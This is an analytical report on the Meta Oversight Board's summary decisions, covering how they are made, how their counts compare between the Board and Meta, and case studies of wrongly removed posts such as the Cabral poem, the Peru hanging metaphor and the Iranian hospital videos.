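# The Oversight Board's summary decisions on Meta's enforcement errors

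## How summary decisions are made and how many there are

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, to remove posts or leave them up. Meta set up the Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust, with grants the company cannot take back. Meta added $30 million in 2024 to fund the Board's work through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. Members come from seven regions of the world and serve three-year terms. Meta must carry out their ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law.

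For its first two years the Board published only long rulings, 35 of them by February 2023. That year it added a shorter form, the summary decision, for cases in which little remains in dispute because Meta has admitted a mistake and reversed its decision after the Board raised the post with the company. These mistakes are either over-enforcement, which means removing posts that do not break the rules (false positives), or under-enforcement, which means failing to remove posts that do.

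### From an appeal to a ruling

Someone whose post Meta removed, or who reported a post that Meta left up, must first ask the company to review its decision. If Meta stands by the decision and the case is eligible for outside review, it sends the person a reference number with its answer. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025, the person then has 15 days to appeal to the Board. On the submission form, they can explain why Meta was wrong, why they posted or reported the material, and how the decision could affect others. Disputes over private messages, Marketplace listings and copyright removals, among others, are not eligible. Meta can also refer cases itself but rarely does. It referred 8 of the 558,235 cases that reached the Board in 2024.

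The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes how employees filter the appeals, read those that remain and draw up a longlist. They follow criteria from the Board and from its Case Selection Committee, a rotating group of at least five Board members. The committee then picks a shortlist from the longlist, so Board members never see the cases of the great majority of people who appeal.

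The shortlist then goes to Meta for legal review. The formal purpose is to let Meta remove cases that the Board has no power to hear, for instance because a ruling could expose the company or the Board's members to criminal liability. Meta also learns from the list which few posts, out of hundreds of thousands, the Board may soon discuss in public. Once the committee has a shortlist, Meta sometimes concludes that its original decision was wrong and reverses it. The Rulebook's account of legal review does not mention asking Meta to reconsider the merits, so these reversals look like a by-product of the review.

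The committee meets to discuss the shortlisted cases and selects some of them by consensus, or by simple majority if it can't reach consensus. It normally has 90 days from the date of the appeal. If Meta has already reversed its decision, the committee can send the case for full review, choose it for a summary decision, or decline it.

Before 2023, the Board did not issue summary decisions. It wrote full decisions in a small number of the reversed cases and described the rest in a few lines in its quarterly transparency reports. When it announced the reform in February 2023, the Board argued that lessons from these cases could keep Meta from repeating its mistakes, and that details of the original errors might help researchers and civil society groups. The reform also introduced procedures for expedited decisions in emergencies, which the bylaws had allowed for some time but the Board had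 never used.

The Board can still give a case a full review after Meta reverses its decision. One of its earliest rulings, in January 2021, concerned a post about breast cancer symptoms that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had already restored after conceding the error. In an update to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), the company replied that the post needed no further action, but that it would look for identical posts in a similar context. The Board also ruled after a reversal in "Öcalan's isolation", a case about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. It counts both among its most important decisions. The Board has good reason to keep this option, because Meta could otherwise remove any awkward case from its review by restoring one post.

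### The rule and the three kinds of decision

Article 2, Section 2.1.3 of the bylaws allows summary decisions when Meta determines that it acted incorrectly on a post and reverses its decision. The committee "may choose to select the case for summary decision", so nobody has a right to one. The Board's co-chairs determine the procedure, and a panel votes on the result without a vote of the full Board.

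The rules leave nearly everything about summary decisions to the co-chairs. The 2024 Rulebook sets out the steps for standard and expedited cases but has no chapter on summary ones. Meta may amend Section 2.1.3 of the bylaws after consulting the Board, with the consent of the trustees in their role as managers. But Meta could not abolish summary decisions by itself, because any amendment that removes an authority from the Board needs the agreement of two thirds of the Board's members.

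| | Standard | Expedited | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | A panel of five; the whole Board then reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel | A panel, with no full-Board vote | A panel, with no full-Board vote |
| Information | The user's statement, Meta's case history and reasons, answers to the panel's questions, outside research | The same file, though the Board may drop the user's statement or shorten the time for it | What is "reasonably necessary to decide the case" |
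| Public comment | The Board may invite it | None | None |
| Time limit | A target of 90 days after the Board announces the case | 30 days at most | None in the bylaws |
| Binding on Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precedent | Can set one | No separate rule in the Rulebook | None |

The Board has described the voting on summary decisions in two ways. In February 2023 it announced that a panel of members would approve them. When the first three appeared later that year, it said that the Case Selection Committee drafts and votes on them. The June 2025 bylaws give the vote to "the panel", as does the standard notice on rulings such as *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024). These accounts are compatible if the committee's members act as the panel. The bylaws define a panel only as the members assigned to a particular case, and require five members only in standard cases. Alternatively,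 the Board may have changed its practice after the first few rulings.

A summary decision is binding, but Meta has already done what it requires, so its effect is to prevent the company from reversing course again. The bylaws also require Meta, after a Board decision, to check whether identical posts in a parallel context are still on its platforms, and to act on them if it has the technical and operational capacity. They make no exception for summary decisions. This duty may matter more than the ruling itself to a user whose post resembles one that Meta wrongly removed, although Meta judges its own capacity.

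The lack of precedential value matters more for the Board's later work. When staff prepare a shortlist of cases, they note earlier cases that set a precedent for those on it. A summary decision cannot be one of these precedents, so one user's success gives no formal advantage to a second user with the same complaint.

In its online list of rulings, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Oversight Board describes only standard decisions as including recommendations, which are proposals for changing Meta's rules or systems. Meta does not have to follow them, but it must respond publicly within 60 days. A summary decision can still refer to an older recommendation. In one, the Board repeated its call for more staff capacity in HIPO, the system Meta uses to pick out likely wrongful removals for another review.

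### Posts that Meta wrongly left up

Most summary decisions concern removals, but Section 2.1.3 covers any decision that Meta got wrong and reversed, including decisions to leave a post up. Two of the first three summary decisions concerned legitimate posts that Meta had removed: a poem about the anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral and a figurative remark about hanging Peru's president. The third concerned a post that Meta had left up, which attacked an identifiable woman and compared her to a truck.

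Meta's Bullying and Harassment policy forbids attacking private individuals through negative descriptions of their bodies and making claims about their sexual activity, and the post did both. People viewed it more than two million times and users reported it more than 500 times, but Meta removed it only after the Board brought an appeal to the company's attention. The Board was concerned that such failures deter women and members of other marginalized groups from speaking openly online.

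Hundreds of users had reported this post to Meta, and the size of its audience alone might have prompted a closer look. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that Meta can leave up a post that plainly breaks its rules despite hundreds of reports.

### How many there are

Meta began reversing its decisions in shortlisted cases well before the Board issued summary decisions. By February 2023 it had done so in about 80 cases, more than twice the number of full decisions the Board had published by then. The total was around 100 when the first summary decisions appeared. In the vast majority of these cases, Meta restored a post it had wrongly removed.

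Summary decisions quickly became a large part of the Board's output. The Board issued 53 decisions in 2023, of which 29 were summary, 22 standard and 2 expedited, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. For 2024 it counted 65 decisions, of which 31 were summary, 32 standard and 2 expedited.

*H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta's half-yearly account of its dealings with the Board, gives the same numbers of standard and expedited decisions for 2024 as the Board does, but only 19 summary decisions. This is probably because the Board often settles several similar appeals in one text. For example, *Proud Boys news article* (Oversight Board, 2024) is a single ruling with two case numbers, about two posts that linked to the same news report. If the Board counts case numbers and Meta counts texts, a dozen extra case numbers in such rulings would account for the whole gap.

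However, bundling explains the difference only if Meta counted each bundle once for summary decisions but counted expedited decisions case by case. The two expedited decisions of 2024 both concerned violence after Venezuela's election, and the Board's co-chairs refer to them in the annual report as one decision covering several cases, yet both the Board and Meta count two. Such inconsistent counting is quite possible in a report put together from several spreadsheets, but neither organization has confirmed it.

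The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from a count of the Board's online list as of October 24, 2026, sorted by the year in the case number. The count leaves out some entries, so the totals are minimums.

| Year in case number | Summary rulings | Posts covered | Posts wrongly removed | Posts wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 9 | at least 26 | 21 | 5 |
| 2026 (to October 24) | at least 9 | at least 18 | 15 | 3 |

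Bundling now greatly affects comparisons over time. The Oversight Board decided fifteen appeals over breast cancer awareness posts in one ruling, and these make up more than half of the posts in the 2025 row. In a 2026 ruling, it grouped five posts in which people had used slurs about themselves or in a positive sense. Comparing the 26 posts of 2025 with the Board's total of 31 for 2024 shows a modest decline, or none once the missing entries are added, while comparing the 9 rulings with Meta's 19 shows a drop of about half. Comparing posts is safer, because the Board's own totals appear to count cases.

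Six of the eighteen rulings concern under-enforcement, where Meta left up material it should have removed. Such rulings are a minority in both years. The material includes a comment mocking a wheelchair user, which the Oversight Board took up in 2026, and three comments calling for the ethnic cleansing of Albanians in Kosovo, which it handled as one case.

### Why these counts give no error rate

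Summary decisions are very rare compared with appeals. The Board received 398,597 appeals in 2023 and 558,235 in 2024, for a total of 956,832. Sixty summary decisions is about one for every 16,000 of those appeals. The Board reports that appeals rose 33 percent between the two years, but its published totals show an increase of 40 percent, so it may have revised the earlier figure.

The figure of 6 in 100,000 is the share of appeals that led to summary decisions, not Meta's error rate. The sixty cases are those the Board had the time and wish to write up. With twice the staff, it might have published 120, and Meta's accuracy would have been the same. Nearly all the other appeals ended without a Board ruling on who was right. An error rate would also have to be calculated from all of Meta's decisions about posts, including the many that nobody contests.

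The share of shortlisted cases that Meta reverses overstates its overall error rate because of how cases reach the shortlist. People appeal when they feel wronged, staff search the appeals for cases that meet the Board's criteria, and members choose the most significant of those. The share can also stay the same when the error rate changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that Meta removes a million posts and gets 1 percent of them wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. Staff could easily shortlist 50 cases, of which 30 turn out to be mistakes. If Meta instead got 10 percent wrong, staff might again produce a shortlist with 30 mistakes in 50, so the share would still be 60 percent.

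The published figures show that the Board does not pick its cases in proportion to the appeals. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 3 percent of the cases that people submitted in 2024, yet at least four of the eighteen rulings from 2025 and 2026 concern countries there (Somalia, Kenya, Senegal and Ethiopia). Similarly, the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, Meta's rule against supporting groups and people it has designated as dangerous, is not among the five policies that led to the most appeals for restoration in 2024, the fifth of which accounted for only 7.4 percent. Yet the policy comes up repeatedly in summary decisions, including the Cabral and Proud Boys cases and one about a cartoon on the Taliban's oppression of women. The Board means to choose important cases, so this is not a fault in its method, but the results cannot be read as a representative sample.

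The number of reversals also depends on Meta's willingness to concede. Because a public ruling may follow, Meta has some reason to give way in doubtful cases, which would raise the number. Meta can also defend decisions that the Board later overturns, and those errors are not counted among Meta's reversals.

The 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of how common that second situation is. The Board reported that it overturned Meta's original decision about 90 percent of the time that year, or in roughly 48 of 53 decisions. But every summary decision counts as overturned by definition, because Meta has to reverse itself before the Board can issue one. Excluding the 29 summary decisions leaves 24 standard and expedited ones, of which the Board overturned about 19, or close to 80 percent. The Board also selects these cases, so even the lower figure describes contested and important cases rather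 than Meta's ordinary decisions.

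## Posts mistaken for support of dangerous groups

Under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, users may not support designated people and groups, but they may report on, discuss and condemn them. To apply it correctly, Meta has to work out whom a post is about and what its author thinks of them. Meta decided all five of the main cases below under this policy and got at least one of these judgments wrong in each.

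### What the policy forbids and allows

Meta's published policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, divides designated groups into two tiers. Tier 1 contains terrorist, hate and criminal organizations. Tier 2 contains armed groups that fight states or soldiers without deliberately attacking civilians, along with groups that prepare or advocate violence. Meta also forbids support for certain attacks and for four ideologies, including Nazism and white supremacy.

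| What Meta removes | What it means | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorification | Justifying a group's violence or hate, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to join | Yes | Yes |
| Material support | Raising money, sending supplies or recruiting | Yes | Yes |
| Other support | Passing on a group's messages on its behalf, or calling on people to act for it | Yes | No |
| Representation | Claiming to be a member, or running a page in a group's name | Yes | Yes |
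| Unclear references | Mentions without a clear purpose, such as obscure jokes or pictures with no caption | Yes | No |

Meta makes exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. News reporting means sharing information to raise awareness of events that involve designated groups or people, such as a headline that al-Shabaab has claimed responsibility for an attack. Neutral discussion covers facts, questions and commentary that express no positive judgment. Condemnation includes criticism, disgust and mockery. Meta may also allow satire that would otherwise break the rules, but only with extra context.

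Users must make their purpose clear, or Meta removes the post by default. A post can therefore count as unclear even if a patient reader would understand it.

All five posts date from 2023, when the policy was worded differently. Until December 29 of that year, Meta banned "praise". *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Oversight Board's advisory opinion on the policy, says this included speaking positively about a designated group or aligning oneself with its ideology. Meta then replaced "praise" with "glorification" and "unclear references". The new wording still covers some praise, because a positive remark about a Tier 1 group can count as an unclear reference even if it does not glorify the group's violence. The Intercept (2023), reporting on the new wording while it was still internal, thought "glorification" would probably be as ambiguous as "praise".

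Meta already allowed reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but did not define them in the policy until August 29, 2023. It removed its examples that December and restored them in February 2024.

When the Board wrote its opinion, the exceptions also did not cover posts that called a designated person "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta was removing every such post, even news reports, and thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

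Users cannot check who is on Meta's list, because the company keeps it private. Meta draws partly on the US government's public lists of terrorists and drug traffickers, and its own list is at least as extensive as those.

The Board does not say in any of the five decisions how Meta found the post, or whether a person or an automated system removed it. An automated system could have been a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a post breaks a rule. It could also have been a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images and videos already judged to break the rules, which Meta uses to find and remove copies. In its own notices, such as *Cartoon Showing Taliban Oppression Against Women* (2024), Meta writes only that it removed the posts "upon initial review", which could mean review by a person or an automated system. Meta presumably upheld each removal when the user first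 asked for a review, but the Board does not describe those reviews.

### The poem about Amílcar Cabral

The Oversight Board's *Anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral* (case 2023-017-FB-UA) contains Meta's fullest explanation of a mistake. In January 2023, a Facebook user posted in French to mark the anniversary of Cabral's 1973 assassination. Cabral had led the revolution against Portuguese rule in Guinea-Bissau and Cabo Verde. The post contained a poem praising that struggle and its effect across Africa. The user said the poem dated from 1973 and had appeared in an African-Asian journal. Meta removed the post under its ban on praising, supporting or representing dangerous people and groups.

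After the Board raised the case, Meta said that Cabral was not a designated person but could be mistaken for someone who was. The post's reference to the 1973 assassination showed which man the user meant. Neither Meta nor the Board has named the other person or said outright that the two men have similar names, but the Board describes Meta's correction as covering posts "naming him", which suggests that they do.

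The poem did praise Cabral, so the only mistake was about who he was. If he had been designated, the policy of the time would have supported removing the poem, because praise does not fall under the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation. Meta could have kept the post up if someone there had known who Cabral was or checked the date. The mistake could have come from a classifier that had learned to associate the name with a terrorist, or from a reviewer who found a similar name on the list and did not check further.

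Meta also changed its enforcement practice to prevent mistaken removals of posts praising Cabral, and the Board wrote that the change would apply to similar posts across the platform. This goes further than Meta's duty under the bylaws to look for identical posts, because it should also help people who write something different about him. Meta has not explained the change, which might have been an exemption in its software or a note to its reviewers. Meta's *Post Commemorating the Death of Amilcar Cabral* (2023), a notice from the day of the ruling, mentions neither the confusion nor the correction, and says there will be no further updates.

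The Board hoped that further work on the policy and on Meta's moderation systems would reduce the error rate more generally. The correction covers only one name, and Meta has since made the same kind of mistake with another. The Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) concerns two Facebook users in Ethiopia who shared a press release in which a political party announced that it had recovered its head office in Addis Ababa and thanked those who had helped. The party had once fought the government, which took it off its terrorist list in 2018, but its armed wing split away and kept fighting. Meta designates a similarly named organization, probably that armed faction, as a Tier 2 group. Meta restored both posts after concluding that they were about the party. The Board cited the Cabral case among its earlier examples and criticized Meta's "continued careless enforcement".

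The similar names do not fully explain these removals. Material support is the only kind of support that Meta's current policy bans for Tier 2 groups. Sharing a group's official communications counts as other support, which Meta bans only for Tier 1. The posts should therefore have been acceptable even if the armed faction had written the press release, unless Meta saw a message of thanks about an office as glorification or representation.

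### A Syrian protest video

Meta explained much less in the case covered by the Oversight Board's *Syria Protest*. In August 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of Abdul Baset al-Sarout, a Syrian football player who became a symbol of opposition to then president Bashar al-Assad and died in 2019. In the video, al-Sarout calls the opposition a thorn in the regime's side and says that the revolution continues. The video had about 30,000 views. The user told the Board that the account was a non-profit page for spreading information and raising awareness.

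Meta removed the video under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. After hearing from the Board, it decided that the video contained no reference to any designated person or group. Meta's notice, *Syria Protest* (2024), calls al-Sarout a rebel but does not explain why the company had thought the policy applied. Meta may have confused him with a designated person, as it did with Cabral. Or a classifier or reviewer may have taken combative language about an uprising as a sign that a designated group was involved. Meta could fix the first mistake by correcting one name, but fixing the second would require changing how it treats a whole class of political speech.

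The Board concluded that "errors of this sort are all too frequent" and told Meta to make reducing them a high priority. It based this conclusion on cases it had selected itself, which show that the error recurs but not how often. The Board also repeated earlier recommendations about both human review and automated enforcement, so its recommendations don't indicate which of the two failed in this case.

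### Criticism taken for praise

In January 2023 an Instagram user in Turkey posted a video that opens with part of an interview with Ye, the American rapper formerly known as Kanye West. Ye says that he likes Hitler and denies that Hitler killed six million Jews. The video then cuts to a man, apparently a television reporter, who responds with outrage and describes how members of his family died in the Holocaust. The user added Turkish subtitles and a caption saying that a reporter was responding to Kanye West.

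According to the Oversight Board's *Responding to antisemitism* (case 2023-024-IG-UA), Meta removed the video under both its ban on praising designated people, who include Hitler, and its Hate Speech policy's ban on Holocaust denial. Meta's own notice, *Responding to Antisemitism* (2023), mentions only the rule on dangerous people and groups. Both policies allow users to show offensive material to condemn it, so if the Board's account is complete, Meta failed to apply two exceptions to the same video.

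The user told the Board that the video did not support Hitler. Meta then agreed that the video's second part clearly condemned what Ye had said in the first. A reviewer could have watched only the opening, or a matching bank that already held the Ye interview could have flagged the excerpt regardless of what followed. The Board does not say which, if either, happened. It was concerned that such mistakes silence people who are answering hate speech, and it called protecting their posts essential to freedom of expression.

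The Oversight Board's *Cartoon Showing Taliban Oppression Against Women* (case 2024-013-FB-UA) is about a drawing that a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands posted on Facebook in August 2023. It shows three Taliban men sitting on a car crusher, with distressed women underneath. One man presses a button to lower the crusher, and a dial in the background is labeled "oppress-o-meter". The caption refers to two years of Taliban rule and includes the hashtags "#women" and "#oppression".

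Meta removed the cartoon under its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. The artist appealed to the Board, saying it was a satirical comment on the worsening oppression of Afghan women. Meta then accepted that the post did not break the policy, but the Board reports no further explanation of the mistake. The caption alone should have raised doubts, since people who support the Taliban do not usually describe its rule as oppression.

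The Board saw flaws in Meta's enforcement, "particularly when detecting and interpreting images" linked to designated groups, and warned that these flaws could lead Meta to remove political art. The Board does not say whether software or a human reviewer removed this image. The word "detecting" may suggest software, though human reviewers also have to interpret images. A system that identified the Taliban figures but not what they were doing would have made this mistake.

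### News taken for support

The Oversight Board's *Promotional Clip for Interview in Iraq* (case 2025-052-FB-UA) describes a Facebook post by the head of the Iraqi Media Network, a government holding company for media organizations. The post advertised a television interview with Qais al-Khazali, a Shia cleric and politician who leads the paramilitary group and political party Asa'ib Ahl al-Haq. Al-Khazali discusses subjects including American and Iraqi relations with Israel, and the clip contains neither praise nor criticism. Text on the video reads "Exclusive Interview" and gives the broadcast time, and the caption includes the hashtag "#IraqiNews".

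In this case Meta correctly identified a designated person, since it designates both al-Khazali and the group, but it overlooked the exception for news reporting. When Meta reversed the removal, it said that the words "Exclusive Interview" and the hashtag suggested reporting, and that the clip expressed no positive judgment of al-Khazali. The Board blamed Meta's "content moderation systems" for missing the exception, a phrase that could cover both software and staff. It warned that repeated mistakes of this kind make it harder for people to share legitimate news about designated people and groups.

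Meta's explanation shows that whether a post is removed can depend on its caption. Its policy treats directly quoting a designated group as forbidden support unless a caption condemns it, discusses it neutrally or forms part of news reporting. A media executive knows to write "Exclusive Interview" on a clip, but someone who shared the same footage without a caption could lose the post under the rules as written, and Meta would not regard that as a mistake.

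The Board dates the post to August 2023, but Meta's *Promotional Clip for Interview in Iraq* (2025) dates the decision to July 31, 2025, nearly two years later. In the other four cases, the ruling came five to eight months after the post. Given the short deadline for appeals, Meta probably removed the clip long after it was posted, unless the date in the decision is wrong. Meta may have removed it after a new scan of old posts or a user's report.

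Meta has removed reporting and neutral discussion in several similar cases. On the day of the Ye ruling, the Oversight Board also announced a decision about an interview in which a Lebanese activist discussed Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of Hezbollah. The Oversight Board's *Mention of Al-Shabaab* (2023) followed two months later and concerns two posts, one that reported on the armed group and another that condemned it. Meta's *Karachi Mayoral Election Comment* (2023) concerns a graph of election results that included the party Tehreek-e-Labbaik.

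Meta continued to make such mistakes after it had defined its exceptions. The Oversight Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* is about a Facebook reply from December 2024. The user wrote in Bulgarian that the Syrian armed group was among those that had driven out Assad, and linked to its Wikipedia article. Meta restored the reply because the user had not spoken positively of the group.

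In May 2025 a verified journalist posted a report that the British broadcaster Channel 4 had shown in 2013 about a conference on Somalia. The report included footage of al-Shabaab's leaders and flags, and Meta removed the post. According to the Oversight Board's *Journalistic Video on Somalia’s Future*, Meta later accepted that the report presented the footage "with appropriate editorial intervention" and neither glorified nor supported the group.

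## Political speech, satire and reporting removed by mistake

Meta also wrongly removes political posts under rules unrelated to dangerous groups. The four summary decisions discussed here involve its policies on violent threats, bullying and graphic images. In three of them, the post contained words or pictures that Meta normally forbids, so whether it was acceptable depended on why the user had posted them. The fourth post was an altered picture of the American politicians Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, which Meta later found contained nothing forbidden.

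### A metaphor about hanging a president

On November 24, 2022, a Facebook user in Peru wrote in Spanish that "we" would hang Pedro Castillo, then the country's president, and compared this to the execution of the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini. According to the Oversight Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru* (case 2023-016-FB-UA), the user called the statement "metaphorical" and said it was not a threat to fear. The post referred to Castillo's possible "suspension" by a legislative vote amid allegations of corruption. The user added that Castillo need not worry, because the user was not a "filosenderista" like him, meaning a sympathizer of the Peruvian communist terrorist group Sendero Luminoso, or Shining Path.

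Meta removed the post under its Violence and Incitement policy, which covers statements of intent to commit serious violence when Meta believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm. Meta says in the policy that it considers language and context to distinguish casual remarks from credible threats.

Read alone, the sentence about hanging looks like a clear violation because it names a target and a lethal act and states an intention. The rest of the post suggests that it isn't one, but mostly to readers who know something about Peruvian politics.

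| Part of the post | Literal reading | Reading in context | What a reviewer or classifier needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" will hang Castillo | A group intends to kill him | Congress should suspend him from office | Castillo was president and faced impeachment proceedings |
| The comparison with Mussolini | A model for the killing | An exaggerated image of a leader's fall | The user was discussing a vote |
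| "Suspension" | Another word for hanging | A legal step against a president | Peru's legislature could take that step |
| "Metaphorical" | A cover for a real threat | An honest explanation of the sentence | Whether events in Peru supported the explanation |
| Not a "filosenderista" | An obscure insult | A contrast with people who kill for political ends | What Sendero Luminoso was, and that the user was linking Castillo to it |

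A reviewer who read the post to the end would have found the words "metaphorical" and "suspension" without any research. The disclaimer alone could not rule out a real threat, since anyone making one could add the same words, but it was believable because the impeachment proceedings were real. A classifier that scored only the text would not have had that information unless Meta had supplied it.

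About two weeks after the post, Congress impeached Castillo, who had just tried to dissolve it and install an emergency government. A reviewer in November could not have known this outcome, which makes the political interpretation look obvious in hindsight. When Meta reversed the removal, it concluded from the metaphor and the proceedings already under way that the user wanted Castillo suspended or impeached, not hurt.

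The Board does not say whether a person or an automated system removed the post. It found that Meta treats political metaphors inconsistently, and it found the same problem in *Corruption of law enforcement in Indonesia*, another 2023 summary decision, about a video on police corruption.

Even a reviewer who understood the post might have had to remove it. *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street*, a standard decision the Oversight Board issued in March 2024, describes Meta's internal guidance on threats. Moderators remove a post if they find both a threat and a target. They do not judge whether the threat is credible, because Meta considers credibility when it writes the rule, not when it applies it.

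The Board had found the same approach in an earlier standard decision, *Iran protest slogan*. The slogan in that case, "marg bar Khamenei", literally means "death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader, but protesters also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". If Meta applied this guidance in Peru, the removal followed Meta's internal standard but contradicted its published one.

Meta argues that moderators who handle huge numbers of posts cannot easily tell rhetoric from real threats. With a mechanical rule, reviewers who know little about a country will reach the same result, and they will not leave up a death threat because they mistook it for a joke. But the rule also removes figurative speech whose meaning is clear from the post itself, and the Board objected to this.

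### How Meta used the Peru decision in a later case

*Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* is about an Instagram video from July 2023 in which a man confronts a woman for not wearing a hijab. The caption supported the woman and included a Persian phrase that Meta translated as "it is not far to make you into pieces". A classifier flagged the post for human review, but the reviewers disagreed and the post stayed up, partly because of a technical error. After a user reported it, Meta's regional team removed it as a threat against the man. Another reviewer upheld the removal on appeal, and Meta defended it again during legal review. Meta restored the video only after the Board had selected the case.

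Meta told the Board that it had considered the Peru decision before changing its mind. It now thought making someone "into pieces" could mean dismantling the regime, and compared this to the metaphor in the Peruvian post. In its *H2 2023 Transparency Report*, the Board presented this as evidence that summary decisions directly influence Meta's decisions. A summary decision sets no precedent for the Board, but Meta can use one as guidance.

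It is hard to tell how much difference the Peru decision made, because Meta also relied on new advice from its regional team and on two standard decisions, one about the Iranian slogan and one about a call for women to protest in Cuba. The Board had published the Peru decision on June 27, 2023, before the Iranian video went up, yet Meta decided against the video three times. Perhaps the staff who deal with the Board knew about the decision but those who review ordinary posts did not. Meta later removed a post saying that Senegal's former president Macky Sall deserved "the public guillotine", and the Board took up that case in 2025.

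The Board also warned that automation could multiply such mistakes. Classifiers learn from moderators' past decisions, so if moderators remove figurative statements under a rigid rule, a classifier will probably do the same. The Board gave no measurements of this effect.

### A satirical picture during an election campaign

In August 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered version of the poster for *Dumb and Dumber*, a 1994 comedy film. It replaced the two actors' faces with those of Kamala Harris, then the US vice president and a presidential candidate, and her running mate, Tim Walz. As in the original, the figures grab each other's nipples through their clothing. The caption included a shrugging emoji and two raised middle fingers.

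Meta removed the picture under its Bullying and Harassment policy, which bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". It later restored the picture because, as the Oversight Board reports, it does not consider pinching someone's nipple through their clothing to be sexual activity. Meta's own notice, *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), states only that the post did not contain the kind of image that the rule bans. Neither explanation relies on satire or the election.

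The Board put far more weight on both. It called the picture commonplace satire, "instantly recognizable as such", and warned that enforcing the bullying policy too widely during an election could make it harder to criticize candidates. It also doubted whether Meta had adequate systems and resources to judge posts about elections. One picture is weak evidence for such a broad doubt, although the mistake is striking because the candidates were so well known.

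The two explanations would lead to different results for other posts. A reviewer needed only Meta's definition of sexual activity to reach the company's conclusion, but also had to recognize the candidates and the joke to reach the Board's. Knowing the film poster would have explained the pose. Under its own reasoning, Meta could still remove an obviously satirical cartoon if it showed candidates in a pose that the company counts as sexual. The Board might not protect such a cartoon either, since it had earlier decided that two AI-generated images showing the faces of female public figures on nude bodies broke the same rule.

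The Board does not say what removed the picture. An image-matching system or a reviewer who mistook the pose for a sexual act could have made this error, and nothing in the ruling suggests which is more likely.

### Reports of a minister's order to shoot

In June 2025 Kipchumba Murkomen, Kenya's interior minister, told a press conference that police should shoot anyone who approached a police station. Protests that had begun a year earlier over proposed tax increases had just flared up again, after the blogger and teacher Albert Ojwang died in police custody. Critics said that Murkomen's order violated the constitution. An association sued to make him retract it. The High Court declined to declare him unfit for office, allAfrica reported in *Kenya: Court Declines to Declare Murkomen Unfit to Hold Office*.

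The Oversight Board's *Kenya’s Cabinet Secretary Remark* (2025) covers two Facebook posts about a speech by Kenyan Cabinet Secretary Murkomen (cases 2025-059-FB-UA and 2025-060-FB-UA). A user who ran a political news page shared a video of Murkomen saying "anyone who approaches a police station, shoot him", with a Swahili caption reporting that people had heckled him. Another user quoted the order in Swahili without describing the circumstances.

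Meta removed both posts under the Violence and Incitement policy, which bans threats of violence that could lead to death. The policy explicitly allows users to share threats to condemn or raise awareness of them. Murkomen made the threat, and the users were telling others about it.

Meta accepted that the video's caption reported the heckling. The quotation was harder to assess because the user had not explained why they posted it. Meta noted that news outlets were covering Murkomen's comments at the time and that nothing else in the post suggested violent speech. It concluded that the user was probably raising awareness, and called the post an example of citizen journalism.

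This is more generous than Meta's approach to dangerous groups, where it removes many posts whose purpose is unclear. It carries some risk, since a supporter of the shootings could have posted the same quotation to endorse them. Meta had to infer the user's purpose from events in Kenya, and a reviewer who had not followed the news there could not have done so.

In this case the Board does identify human involvement, saying that the moderators "who originally reviewed both posts" did not follow its guidance on considering context. Automation may also have been involved earlier, since either a classifier or a user's report could have brought the posts to the moderators. Meta's notice, also called *Kenya's Cabinet Secretary Remark* (2025), refers only to the usual "initial review".

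### Graphic videos from Iran

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) concerns two videos posted to Instagram in February 2026, after the Iranian authorities violently suppressed nationwide protests and cut off internet access. Both showed severely injured people, some presumably dead. The Board lists it as a summary decision, with case numbers 2026-046-IG-UA and 2026-047-IG-UA.

One video showed a hospital in Tehran on January 8, according to its Farsi caption. The user warned viewers about distressing scenes and wrote that nobody could dismiss the events as accidents. In the appeal, the user claimed to be a professional journalist and described the footage as evidence of a massacre. The other video showed morgues in Mashhad. The user who posted it wrote in the caption that it revealed the true scale of the tragedy of January 9, and wanted to help people find the bodies of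 relatives.

Meta removed both videos under its Violent and Graphic Content policy, which forbids videos of visible innards and burning people outside medical settings. Meta says in the policy's introduction that it allows people to raise awareness of human rights abuses and armed conflict. But in an April 2026 ruling on several other graphic posts, the Oversight Board noted that Meta had not written this exception into the policy's specific rules. A reviewer working only from those rules could therefore have missed it.

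Meta also still removes such footage by default. It allows the footage with a warning when there is additional context, which it considers when a post is escalated to specialist staff for review. Users whose posts never reach those staff may therefore not benefit from the exception.

Meta said it restored the videos because the captions contained language that raised awareness and the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. It put both videos behind a warning screen and limited them to adults, as it usually does with graphic footage from medical settings. It is unclear whether the captions would have been enough without the hospital and the morgues. If not, Meta might still remove videos of similar injuries filmed on the street, where security forces were using firearms against protesters.

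The Board does not say what removed the Iranian videos. It can be specific when it has the information, as in *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a case about the aftermath of a strike in Gaza, where it stated that Meta's automated systems had removed a video under the same policy. Its silence about the Iranian videos is not evidence that automated systems removed them too.

### Why late restoration may not repair the harm

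The Board does not give the date of removal or restoration in any of the four rulings. Meta had restored each post by the time the Board published its decision, so each was down for at most the time between its posting and the decision's publication.

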